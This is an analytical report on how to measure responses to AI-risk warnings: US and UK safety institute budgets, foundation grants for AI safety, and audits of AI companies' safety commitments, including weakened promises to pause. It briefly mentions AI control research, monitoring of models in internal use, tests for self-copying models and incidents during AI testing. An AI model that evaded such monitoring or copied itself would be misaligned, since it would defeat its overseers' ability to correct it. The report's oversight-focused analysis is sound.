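Budget amounts change a good deal between stages. The 2026 act that funds the Commerce and Justice departments and the main science agencies provided $82.6 billion, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) put at 22.5 percent more than the administration requested. The White House can also take back money after Congress appropriates it, through a "pocket rescission" made so late in the fiscal year that Congress has no time to stop it. Senator Patty Murray wanted to restrict the practice in this summer's stopgap funding bill, but the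 Senate's draft left the restriction out, according to Roll Call's *Senate's funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026).

### CAISI's budget

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and a House bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Anyone tracing its budget over time has to search for all four names. Its funding comes through the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency in the Commerce Department.

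For fiscal 2026, Congress put the centre's figure in the explanatory statement that accompanied the act. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for the centre. Because the $10 million was only a maximum, NIST could have given the centre $6 million and still followed the instructions. President Trump signed the act on 23 January, almost four months into the fiscal year. NIST then had 45 days to submit a plan for spending the money.

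The figures for fiscal 2027 differ much more:

| Who proposed or decided it | Stage | Amount for the year |
|---|---|---|
| The president | Request | $28 million |
| House Appropriations Committee | Proposed appropriation | Up to $15 million |
| House Science Committee | Proposed authorisation | $20 million |
| Representative Jay Obernolte | Amendment to the authorisation, withdrawn | $100 million |
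| Congress | Stopgap in force since October | 2026 rate, up to $10 million |

All five numbers are accurate, but only the last one pays anyone's salary.

The request comes from *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026). It gives the centre's current budget as $11.0 million, $1 million above the ceiling in the explanatory statement. NIST may be counting some of its other AI money, but a scorer should ask, because the proposed increase is 155 percent measured from $11.0 million and 180 percent measured from the $10 million ceiling.

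The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes, which include the centre, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The centre's share would rise from 1.3 to 3.8 percent. A budget increase is a clearer sign of priority when the parent agency's budget is being cut than when it is also growing.

In May the House Appropriations Committee (2026) proposed "up to $15,000,000", about half the requested amount. That sum also has to cover a new grant programme on the security and location of AI chips, which has no separate amount set aside. If $5 million went to the grants, the centre would have $10 million for everything else, the same amount it had in 2026.

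Obernolte's authorisation bill would allow $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called this level insufficient for the centre's many responsibilities and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year. He then withdrew the amendment, admitting that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure, and the committee passed the bill unanimously. Recording this as Congress rejecting $100 million a year would be wrong, because nobody voted on the amendment.

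On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the 2027 spending bill. The summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, gives $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate figure for the centre, so the total doesn't show what the centre would receive. The committee's members had yet to amend or vote on this draft.

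Trapnell (2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*) reported on 30 November that Congress had not finished the 12 annual spending bills and that the stopgap would expire on 11 December. Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriations committee member, had heard talk only of another stopgap, lasting until February or March. The administration has reportedly suggested 31 March. By then, half the fiscal year would have passed at the old funding rate, and any increase would arrive too late to pay for much hiring. So far, the alarm of the summer and autumn has not changed the centre's budget.

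Congress could raise CAISI's funding more quickly through a stopgap bill. A stopgap normally continues existing funding, but Congress can add exceptions, known as anomalies, for particular programmes. The White House has sent Congress a list of the exceptions it wants, which Trapnell says includes defence, the Golden Dome missile shield, wildfires and unnamed "other priorities". An exception for CAISI in the final text would be good evidence that somebody considered its work urgent.

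### Safety money or industrial policy

Gates and Szakal say the extra $17 million is for speeding up AI innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI, and the country's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". They also say it is for testing and research on commercial AI systems, including cybersecurity and chemical and biological threats, and for analysis of leading Chinese models.

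A coder using the first description would classify the money as industrial policy, while one using the second would count much of it as a response to expert warnings, which have included biological weapons and cyberattacks for years. The Senate committee's reasons are similar to the first description. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and two other agencies as a way to enhance American competitiveness.

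The best solution is to record the purpose and the activity in separate columns. Uptake depends on what an institution does, so tests for dangerous capabilities count even if the official who paid for them only wanted to increase sales of American software. The stated purpose matters later, as evidence about whether the warning prompted the activity. Since NIST has not divided the $17 million between tasks, the amount for safety could be from very little to nearly all of it, and a scorer should report that range.

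The chip grants in the House committee's report are just as ambiguous. Technology that confirms a chip's location could help the US stop smuggling to China. It could also help governments track large computing resources, as the pause letter called for in March 2023.

An agency's purpose has a practical effect on safety. If its job is to help American AI dominate the market, its staff will find it much harder to publish a poor test result for an American model than for a Chinese one.

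### AISI's £120 million

In the UK, the Chancellor announces spending in a Budget, but Parliament votes the money to departments separately, in documents called Estimates. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) came out on 24 October, four days before the Budget, and promised AISI "an additional £120 million". At that point the increase was a level 2 commitment, although AISI was already at level 3. Burnham abolished the technology department, which AISI used to belong to, so anyone tracking the increase also needs to find out which department's Estimate now includes AISI.

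The number of years the funding covers matters most, but neither the Treasury's promise to AISI nor Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) states it. The Treasury also promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry, and Reuters listed an extra £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. If these are the same programme, it lasts a little over two years, and AISI's money might cover the same period, though this is weak evidence.

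According to the Associated Press, AISI's existing budget is about eight times CAISI's, which makes it roughly $80 million (£60 million). The table shows what the increase would mean over different periods.

| Period | Extra money per year | Increase over £60 million |
|---|---|---|
| One year | £120 million | 200% |
| Two years | £60 million | 100% |
| Four years | £30 million | 50% |

Even over four years, the increase would be large for an agency of this size. It would be smaller if ministers also cut AISI's existing budget, so the figure to check is the agency's total budget next year.

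The package came to about £600 million, and the items on Reuters' list add up to £621 million. Reuters described it as largely aimed at health and security threats from AI, but the share that responds to the warnings depends on which items a coder counts. Counting only AISI's funding gives 19 percent. Adding the £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for cyber defence brings the share to 67 percent. The biosecurity money includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, which would help in an attack planned with a chatbot but also in an ordinary outbreak. Much of the rest is industrial policy, such as £60 million to invest in British AI companies and £18 million for a chip design academy.

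OpenAI and Anthropic will also offer up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Adding these would inflate the package by almost a third, but they shouldn't be counted because they come from private companies and £200 million is only the maximum. The credits also can't be used to pay salaries, and they may cost the companies much less than their face value to provide. They go to the biosecurity laboratory and not to AISI, which tests these companies' models and could face a conflict of interest if it accepted them.

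Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the funding package with recent security incidents during AI testing. The timing fits, but it would fit for any spending that autumn.

### How the comparison changes the verdict

The table compares CAISI's $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026 with other amounts to give a sense of its size. The other amounts are from the nearest available year.

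| Comparison | Amount | CAISI's $10 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Its own budget in 2024 | $10 million | 100% |
| NIST's AI work, fiscal 2026 | At least $55 million | At most 18% |
| All of NIST, fiscal 2026 | $1.85 billion | 0.5% |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, Senate draft for 2027 | $414 million | 2.4% |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), figure quoted in 2024 | $6.7 billion | 0.15% |
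| US pledge for AI in government-backed research, July 2026 | $5 billion | 0.2% |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, 2025 | More than $12 billion | Less than 0.1% |

An official defending the government would choose the second row and say that almost a fifth of NIST's AI money goes to the centre, while a critic would choose the last row and point out that a single AI company spends more than a thousand times as much. Both calculations are correct, so a scorer should choose the comparison before looking up the numbers.

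The best way to tell whether an agency's funding has changed is to compare its budget with its own past budgets. By this measure the US response is poor, because the centre still has the $10 million it had in 2024, which buys less after inflation. The request for $28 million would change that if Congress granted it. However, this comparison can exaggerate the progress of an agency that started with almost nothing.

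Other regulators' budgets show how much a government spends when it takes responsibility for a dangerous product. The comparison with the FDA is popular but unfair to the government in one respect, because the FDA has to approve medicines and inspect factories, and CAISI has no approval or inspection powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, is a closer match because it is in the same department as CAISI and is much smaller than the FDA. Even so, CAISI's appropriation is only about a fortieth of the amount in the Senate's draft for the bureau.

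Total public spending on AI would show how the government divides its attention between promoting the technology and checking it. This is the hardest figure to find, because agencies define AI differently and keep some military projects secret. As a stand-in, the table uses the $5 billion that *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reported in July. That figure covers only research and is a pledge, not an appropriation. If the government spread it over five years, CAISI's share of annual spending would be 1 percent instead of 0.2 percent.

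Comparing the centre's budget with private spending needs the most care. Testing a model costs far less than building and running one, so nobody should expect the centre to match Anthropic's spending, most of which has nothing to do with safety. Total private investment is also much larger than Anthropic's spending alone. The trend is more informative than the ratio. If the companies release twice as many models and the centre's budget stays the same, the centre has half as much money to test each one.

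Relative to the size of its economy, Britain spends about 60 times as much on its testing institute, AISI, as the US spends on CAISI. The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, and CAISI's budget is about an eighth of AISI's. The difference is striking, given that most of the leading companies are in the US.

### What money doesn't measure

An agency can have money but no staff capable of using it. If a technical specialist costs the government $250,000 a year, including overheads, CAISI's $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. In practice it would have fewer, and losing three or four good ones could end a whole line of testing without changing the budget.

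Most of the evidence in this table comes from the Associated Press's November investigation of the centre, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

| Measure | What to record | CAISI in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Whether there is a permanent head, and how long the post has been empty | No permanent head; NIST's head is also acting director |
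| Staff | Technical specialists in post, and how many have left | Some have left |
| Access to models | Whether companies must provide it, and how long before release | Depends on voluntary agreements |
| Tests run | Which models, for which dangers | Hard to count without published results |
| Reports published | Number per quarter, and whether they include bad news | The centre has stopped publishing |
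| Independence | Who can change or delay a finding | Informal reporting to a White House office |

The leadership problem began in April, when the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months. In August, members of Congress started asking why the centre no longer published its reports on the safety of AI systems. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Such a request alone doesn't show whether a company wants real scrutiny of its products or prefers a friendly federal agency to 50 state regulators.

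Each measure can mislead. Counting published reports may miss some of an agency's work, because an agency that finds serious security flaws has good reason to keep some results secret. The number of tests rises if staff run many small ones. Staff numbers are a poor measure of skill, and rules can restrict them regardless of the budget. Obernolte's bill, for example, would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. He proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too because the right number was not yet clear.

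The *Science* paper calls for an expert oversight institution with technical staff, authority and far more funding. CAISI has only the staff, while AISI has the staff and may soon have the funding. Both governments have partly met the request, but neither has provided the authority.

Outsiders can't confirm the change in CAISI's reporting line as easily as they can confirm an empty post or a missing report. Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the White House had recently and informally brought the centre's staff under one of its own offices. The account is credible, but the White House did not answer specific questions about it.

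Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. This is plausible, because a small agency deep inside the Commerce Department has little chance of delaying a release that the president wants. If they're right, the centre should soon have a permanent head and a larger budget, and companies should change or postpone releases because of its tests. If the critics are right, the centre will publish nothing about American models. Both could happen, in which case the centre would gain influence inside the government while the public learned less about its findings.

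## Tracking grants from foundations and research agencies

Coefficient Giving, a private grantmaker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about a hundred times CAISI's budget. A scorer who counts only government money will therefore miss much of the response. But foundations publish less than governments, and they decide for themselves what counts as AI safety.

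### Building the series

The series needs one row per grant, with the funder, recipient, amount, date, years covered, purpose and total paid so far. The rows come from funders' databases, annual reports and tax filings, all of which have gaps.

Funders' own databases have the most detail, but they are updated late. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that the funding platform last updated on 1 November 2026, found that Coefficient's database still lacked its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, which Coefficient had announced in July. Funders also revise old entries, so it is worth saving a dated copy of every database. One Coefficient fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million in two weeks this autumn, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified some grants.

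The totals in annual reports are too broad to track grants for AI risk. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the funder's giving grew by over 50 percent, but that figure includes causes such as global health.

In the United States, a private foundation has to list every grant on its tax return, including the ones it never announced. The return can arrive more than ten months after the financial year ends, and a grant's stated purpose may be just "general support". Foreign foundations and individual donors don't file these returns. If a donor gives through a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity manages for the donor, the charity's return names the recipient but not the donor.

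Trace, a database that Manifund launched in August, combines many of these records and covers $3.5 billion in grants. An AI assigned most of its cause labels, and the database includes guesses for funders that don't report. Its figure for one such funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, is $25 million for 2026, but Manifund forecasts $40 million in its bulletin, based on private communications.

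### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its figures in the table come from its September post, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant decisions mainly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences is the foundation of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google.

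| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | More than $1 billion | Commitments to technical safety, security and training people for the field; 2026 is a forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate |
| SFF | $34.3 million | $63.1 million | Recommended grants, a few of them outside AI; 2026 is the main round only |
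| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | AI safety awards; 2026 is Manifund's estimate |
| AISI's Alignment Project | Over £15 million | £27 million | Size of a pooled fund at its launch and after it grew, not yearly giving |
| ARIA | Unknown | Unknown | £59 million over several years for one programme |
| US National Science Foundation | Unknown | Unknown | Awards of about $1.5 million each from a joint programme |

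The series is weakest for public research agencies. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has a £59 million budget for its Safeguarded AI programme, but the money isn't assigned to any one year. The National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run AI Forge, which funds university work on understanding and controlling AI systems. Meeting Bengio and colleagues' one-third target on the $5 billion that the US pledged in July would take about 1,100 AI Forge awards.

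Manifund lists 13 funders, whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. (Manifund credits it with $409 million for 2025, more than in the table, because it includes a second fund for catastrophic risks in general.)

I would not lean on that fall in Coefficient's share, because it depends on other funders' forecasts.

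One of the largest figures, $200 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. If Longview only matches its 2025 total and the OpenAI Foundation pays only the $130 million it was finalising in June, Coefficient's share would be 63 percent.

Counting by organisation also understates how concentrated funding is. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of SFF's 2026 main round, almost half of it. Advisers are even scarcer than donors. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient's AI teams, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find projects. If those advisers overlook a problem, hardly anyone will have the money to work on it.

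### Counting each dollar once, in the right year

In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 small grants totalling about $9 million. Adding these grants to Coefficient's total probably counts some of the money twice, although BlueDot also has other donors. Trackers can avoid this by counting money only when it first leaves a donor and listing regrants outside the total.

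Recipients' announcements cause the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* reports commitments to one research group for 2025, from funders that include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. All three also report their own grants, so the announcement is useful for finding missing grants, but adding its figure to the total would count grants twice.

Pooled funds are harder to track by source. According to UK AISI, the Alignment Project's backers include the public agency UK Research and Innovation, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon and Anthropic. Without a figure for each backer, nobody can tell how much of the project's £27 million is public money.

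Large multi-year awards inflate a funder's total for the year they are announced. Coefficient's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that people can't trust, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together the awards add more than $138 million if counted entirely in 2026, but about $58 million a year for the first two years if each is spread evenly over its term. A scorer measuring a funder's decisions should use the full amount, while one measuring what researchers can spend should use the annual figure.

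Some announced money also never arrives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* recommends $34.33 million, but $9.71 million of that is in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors also give. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund reports that the money seems not to have arrived, and the announcement is no longer on the Navigation Fund's website.

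In June, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants. By November, the foundation had not published a list of them. An announced sum like this is level 2 on the response scale, and it reaches level 3 when a recipient has money to spend.

### What climate aid shows about labels

Timing errors and double counting are fairly easy to correct once someone notices them. Classification is a bigger problem, and the best evidence on its size comes from climate aid, where governments have labelled their own projects for decades.

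Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, checked 636,962 aid projects from 21 donor countries. They searched the descriptions for keywords, read the tens of thousands of matches, and then rechecked every project that a donor had labelled but their search had missed.

Donors had labelled 10,414 projects as climate-related. Of these, 4,321 clearly were, 3,226 (31 percent) clearly were not, and 2,867 had descriptions with too little detail to judge. The mislabelled projects included a "Love movie festival" and a project on the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Donors had also left the label off 12,238 projects with a real link to climate, although most of these were about adapting to climate change, which the official definition excluded at the time.

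Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2011) found that labelling varied with the donor government's ideology and with voters' views on the environment. The errors therefore did not look merely careless, and they may not cancel out in a large sample as careless ones might. Foundations don't face voters, but they have reputations to protect, and AI safety has become a popular cause, so their labels may be biased too.

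In 2022 Malte Toetzke, Florian Egli and Anna Stünzi trained a language model on 1,500 projects and ran it on the descriptions of 2.7 million more, from 2000 to 2019. For 2016 to 2019 the model found 64 percent less climate finance than donors had reported, according to Toetzke's account in Climate Change AI's *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022). But Egli (2022), in *COP27*, put the shortfall at around 40 percent.

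Neither account explains the difference, which may arise because the official total has more than one version. Development Initiatives' *Climate finance* notes that most countries count only part of the value of projects in which climate is a secondary aim. Mislabelling doesn't account for the whole gap either, because the researchers counted only projects whose main focus was climate.

When a model disagrees with a funder's label, either could be wrong. In a pilot study, Development Initiatives' *Is climate finance wrongly reported by over a billion dollars per year?* (2023), a model flagged 380 of the World Bank's 1,900 climate projects as doubtful, including a solar power scheme in Morocco, and 47 of the UK's 1,939. The model had matched the Bank's labels only 84 percent of the time in testing, so many of the 380 may be its own mistakes. Its list is useful for deciding which projects a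 person should read first.

### Three AI grants, coded twice

The same choice of definition affects which AI grants count. A narrow definition might cover only work whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic AI risk, while a broad one might cover work to reduce any harm from AI or to help the public understand AI. The table applies both definitions to three grants from SFF's 2025 round.

| Recipient and work | Amount | Narrow | Broad |
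|---|---|---|---|
| METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | $548,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters covering AI | $783,000 | No | Yes |
| Cornell University's Responsible AI Lab, which studies fairness | $170,000 | No | Yes |
| Total | | $548,000 | $1,501,000 |

The broad total is 2.7 times the narrow one. The errors compound because $428,000 of METR's grant was a matching pledge. Excluding the pledge reduces the narrow total to $120,000, or 8 percent of the largest figure someone could honestly report for the same three grants.

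Results are much more consistent when coders ask only whether a grant concerns AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the whole round by cause and put AI funding between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, a gap of 9 percent. Most of the difficulty comes from separating safety from other AI-related work.

Among the large funders, the OpenAI Foundation's grants are the hardest to classify. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Until the foundation publishes the grants, a coder using the narrow definition could count almost none of Manifund's $250 million estimate or nearly all of it. The foundation also runs a separate fund for community groups, and its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* describes some recipients as "using AI to drive impact". Helping a charity use AI does not make AI safer,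 so those grants fall outside even the broad definition unless they also teach people about AI's risks.

Larger grants should get more of the reading time. Coefficient's grants range from $12,000 to $160 million, and misclassifying its grant to Resolution would distort the totals more than misclassifying all 1,276 of BlueDot's grants. Two people should independently read the largest grants and a random sample of the rest, then publish a narrow and a broad total.

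### Whether a grant shows that a funder heeded a warning

Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety more than $5 million in 2022, the year before the center published its statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. Two of the institute's leaders were among the round's twelve evaluators, although their track accounted for only $46,000 of that sum.

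These donors were worried about AI risk before the public warnings and helped fund those warnings. Their grants still count as uptake, but they are weak evidence that a warning persuaded anyone new.

If a funder already concerned about AI risk changes how fast it gives, that is slightly better evidence that it is responding to warnings. Coefficient's commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The increase came before Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, so the alarm in September can't explain it. In its post, Coefficient says that many experts now expect transformative AI sooner, but it also cites rapid technical progress, AI companies' revenue and the prospect of new donors. Expert opinion seems to have sped up Coefficient's existing support for this work.

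Money from funders with no earlier involvement would be stronger evidence. Five of Manifund's 13 funders have either no figure or zero for 2025, yet together they account for about $416 million of the 2026 forecasts. On inspection, none is a clear newcomer:

- The OpenAI Foundation's programme is run by a co-founder of OpenAI, whose chief executive signed the extinction statement.
- Lightcone Commons is a new fund, but its named donors include Tallinn, Moskovitz and two existing AI safety funds.
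- BlueDot has had Coefficient's support since at least 2025.
- The Astralis Foundation had already given out more than $30 million in its first 18 months.
- The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million six days after Coxon resigned, but the foundation Beckers co-founded had supported AI safety groups since 2023.

Public agencies aren't always independent of the people issuing the warnings either. In early 2023, before the open letter calling for an AI pause, the National Science Foundation announced a $20 million programme on safe AI systems, and Open Philanthropy supplied part of the money.

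The Packard Foundation, better known for funding conservation and children's health, is a more promising candidate. Its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together scientists from around the world to work on reducing AI risks. These sums are small. Packard's older tax returns would show whether it had funded similar work before the warnings.

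## Checking AI companies' promises against their conduct

Unlike private foundations, AI companies don't have to file a public record of what they spend on safety, so outsiders mostly rely on what the companies promise and publish. Those promises are hard to check because most are vague and companies sometimes rewrite them.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Each company made the same eight commitments:

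- attack its own models to find dangers, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks
- protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- mark AI-generated sound and images
- report what its models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into a score for each company:

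1. They split the commitments into 30 short excerpts and made each one a yes-or-no indicator.
2. They wrote down what would count as a yes, and tightened the rules when scorers disagreed. To pass on "empowering trust and safety teams", a company had to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.
3. They searched each company's own publications up to 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports.
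4. Two people separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score.
5. The whole team discussed every disagreement and agreed on a final score.

The average was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The worst result was for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (Elsewhere in the paper the figure is 22.9 percent, because Palantir gets full marks for security in one place and none in another. The overall average rounds to 53 percent either way.)

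The overall average is a weak measure of how companies responded to warnings of catastrophe, since many of the indicators concern topics such as watermarks, privacy and job training. Red-teaming is much closer to what the experts asked for, and the average for it was 35 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered all the dangers on the White House's list, which included biological weapons and models that copy themselves.

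The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76 percent. Wang and colleagues call this substantial, but about half of the scores were passes, so much of the agreement could be chance. If the first-round scores had roughly the same mix of passes and failures as the final ones, Krippendorff's alpha would be about 0.51, too low even for tentative conclusions. The discussion afterwards probably improved the scores. Still, another team could easily score a company several points higher or lower, so OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic means very little.

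### When silence counts as failure

A company scored zero on an indicator if the team found no public evidence that it had kept the commitment, even though only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company with strong but undisclosed security would therefore get the same score as a company with no security.

Companies can also justify silence most easily on security, because describing their defences in detail would help a thief. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators by publishing something, so total silence isn't necessary.

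Using "unknown" instead of zero is more accurate. The security commitment has 48 scores, three for each of 16 companies. If Palantir counts as zero, 8 of the 48 are passes and the other 40 are unknown, so the true rate of compliance could be from 17 to 100 percent. That range is nearly useless as a measure of security, and it is so wide because the companies had shown so little.

Yes-or-no scoring can also be too generous. The average for watermarking was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no sound or image models passed automatically. It would have been better to mark those companies "not applicable", since the average among the eight that do make such models was 84 percent. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta passed on protecting children because it works with two child-protection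 groups, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Their main recommendation is to fix these problems when writing the promise. A promise should state its goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it, apply only to companies for which it makes sense, and set a date for a public report.

### The AI Safety Index

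A panel of experts can judge things that a yes-or-no question misses, such as the quality of a safety plan. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses such a panel. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June on nine companies and 37 indicators, and sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in six areas. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades.

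One of the areas, existential safety, is about preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. It covers a company's strategy for controlling such systems, its monitoring of models in internal use, its own safety research and its support for outside researchers.

| Company | Overall grade | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
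| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades come from the index's table, which differs from its text in two places. The text gives OpenAI a C+ overall, but OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. The text also states that no company exceeds a C- in existential safety, which is true but makes the results sound better than they are, because the best grade is a D+.

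The institute's researchers found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for keeping superhuman AI under control. The three companies did better than the others mainly because of their research and their support for outside researchers.

Like Wang and colleagues, the institute relies mostly on what companies disclose and has to assume that their official reports are true. Mistral made a different complaint, telling Axios that the approach penalises companies like itself that release their models' weights, because their customers decide which safety controls to add. That may explain some of Mistral's low score, but not why it has no published safety framework.

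The two studies have four companies in common: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Of these four, Google ranks third and Meta last in both studies. This agreement is some evidence that the rankings are sound, but companies score higher in both studies for publishing a lot, so both rankings could be wrong in the same way.

### Promises to pause

The institute's most important finding is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped the promises to stop that their safety frameworks once included. The leading companies have published these frameworks since 2023 to set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them.

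| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures" | February 2026: delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| OpenAI | First version: "Only models with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below can be deployed" | April 2025: "halt further development" at the Critical level until safeguards are specified, but requirements may change if a rival releases a risky system |
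| Google DeepMind | Version 1.0: "we would put on hold further deployment or development" | Version 2.0: the response "may involve" a hold; versions 3.0 and 3.1: no such commitment |
| Meta | July 2025: "Stop" at the Critical level, "Do not release" at the High level | April 2026: "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" |

Anthropic explained its reasons at length. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three:

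- Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but that didn't prove they could help someone build a weapon.
- Governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.
- A single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to put in place. Anthropic cited a RAND report that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

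The first reason is the weakest. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway, which is a workable way to handle uncertainty. The third is a real difficulty, but on its own it is a reason to stop at that point, as the 2023 policy promised. The case for continuing also depends on a claim Anthropic makes in the new policy, that the world may be no safer if a careful company stops while less careful rivals carry on.

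That is a serious argument, but it could have been made in 2023. Anthropic writes that it expected that it would find some later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped governments would be ready to coordinate by then. The sentence about pausing did not mention that hope. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

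According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Anthropic calls the policy a "living document" that it always planned to revise. Both can be true, since a company can reserve the right to change a promise and still disappoint people who relied on it.

Anthropic's 2023 promise about stopping was a stated commitment, which is level 2 on the response scale. The new version is closer to level 1 because it depends on whether Anthropic believes it has a significant lead, which outsiders can't check. But the same revision added promises that are easy to check, such as a public report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in some cases, an outside review.

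OpenAI's reason is also about competitors. Its announcement of the 2025 version sets four conditions for relaxing its requirements after a rival's release. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective". Outsiders could easily verify only the public admission.

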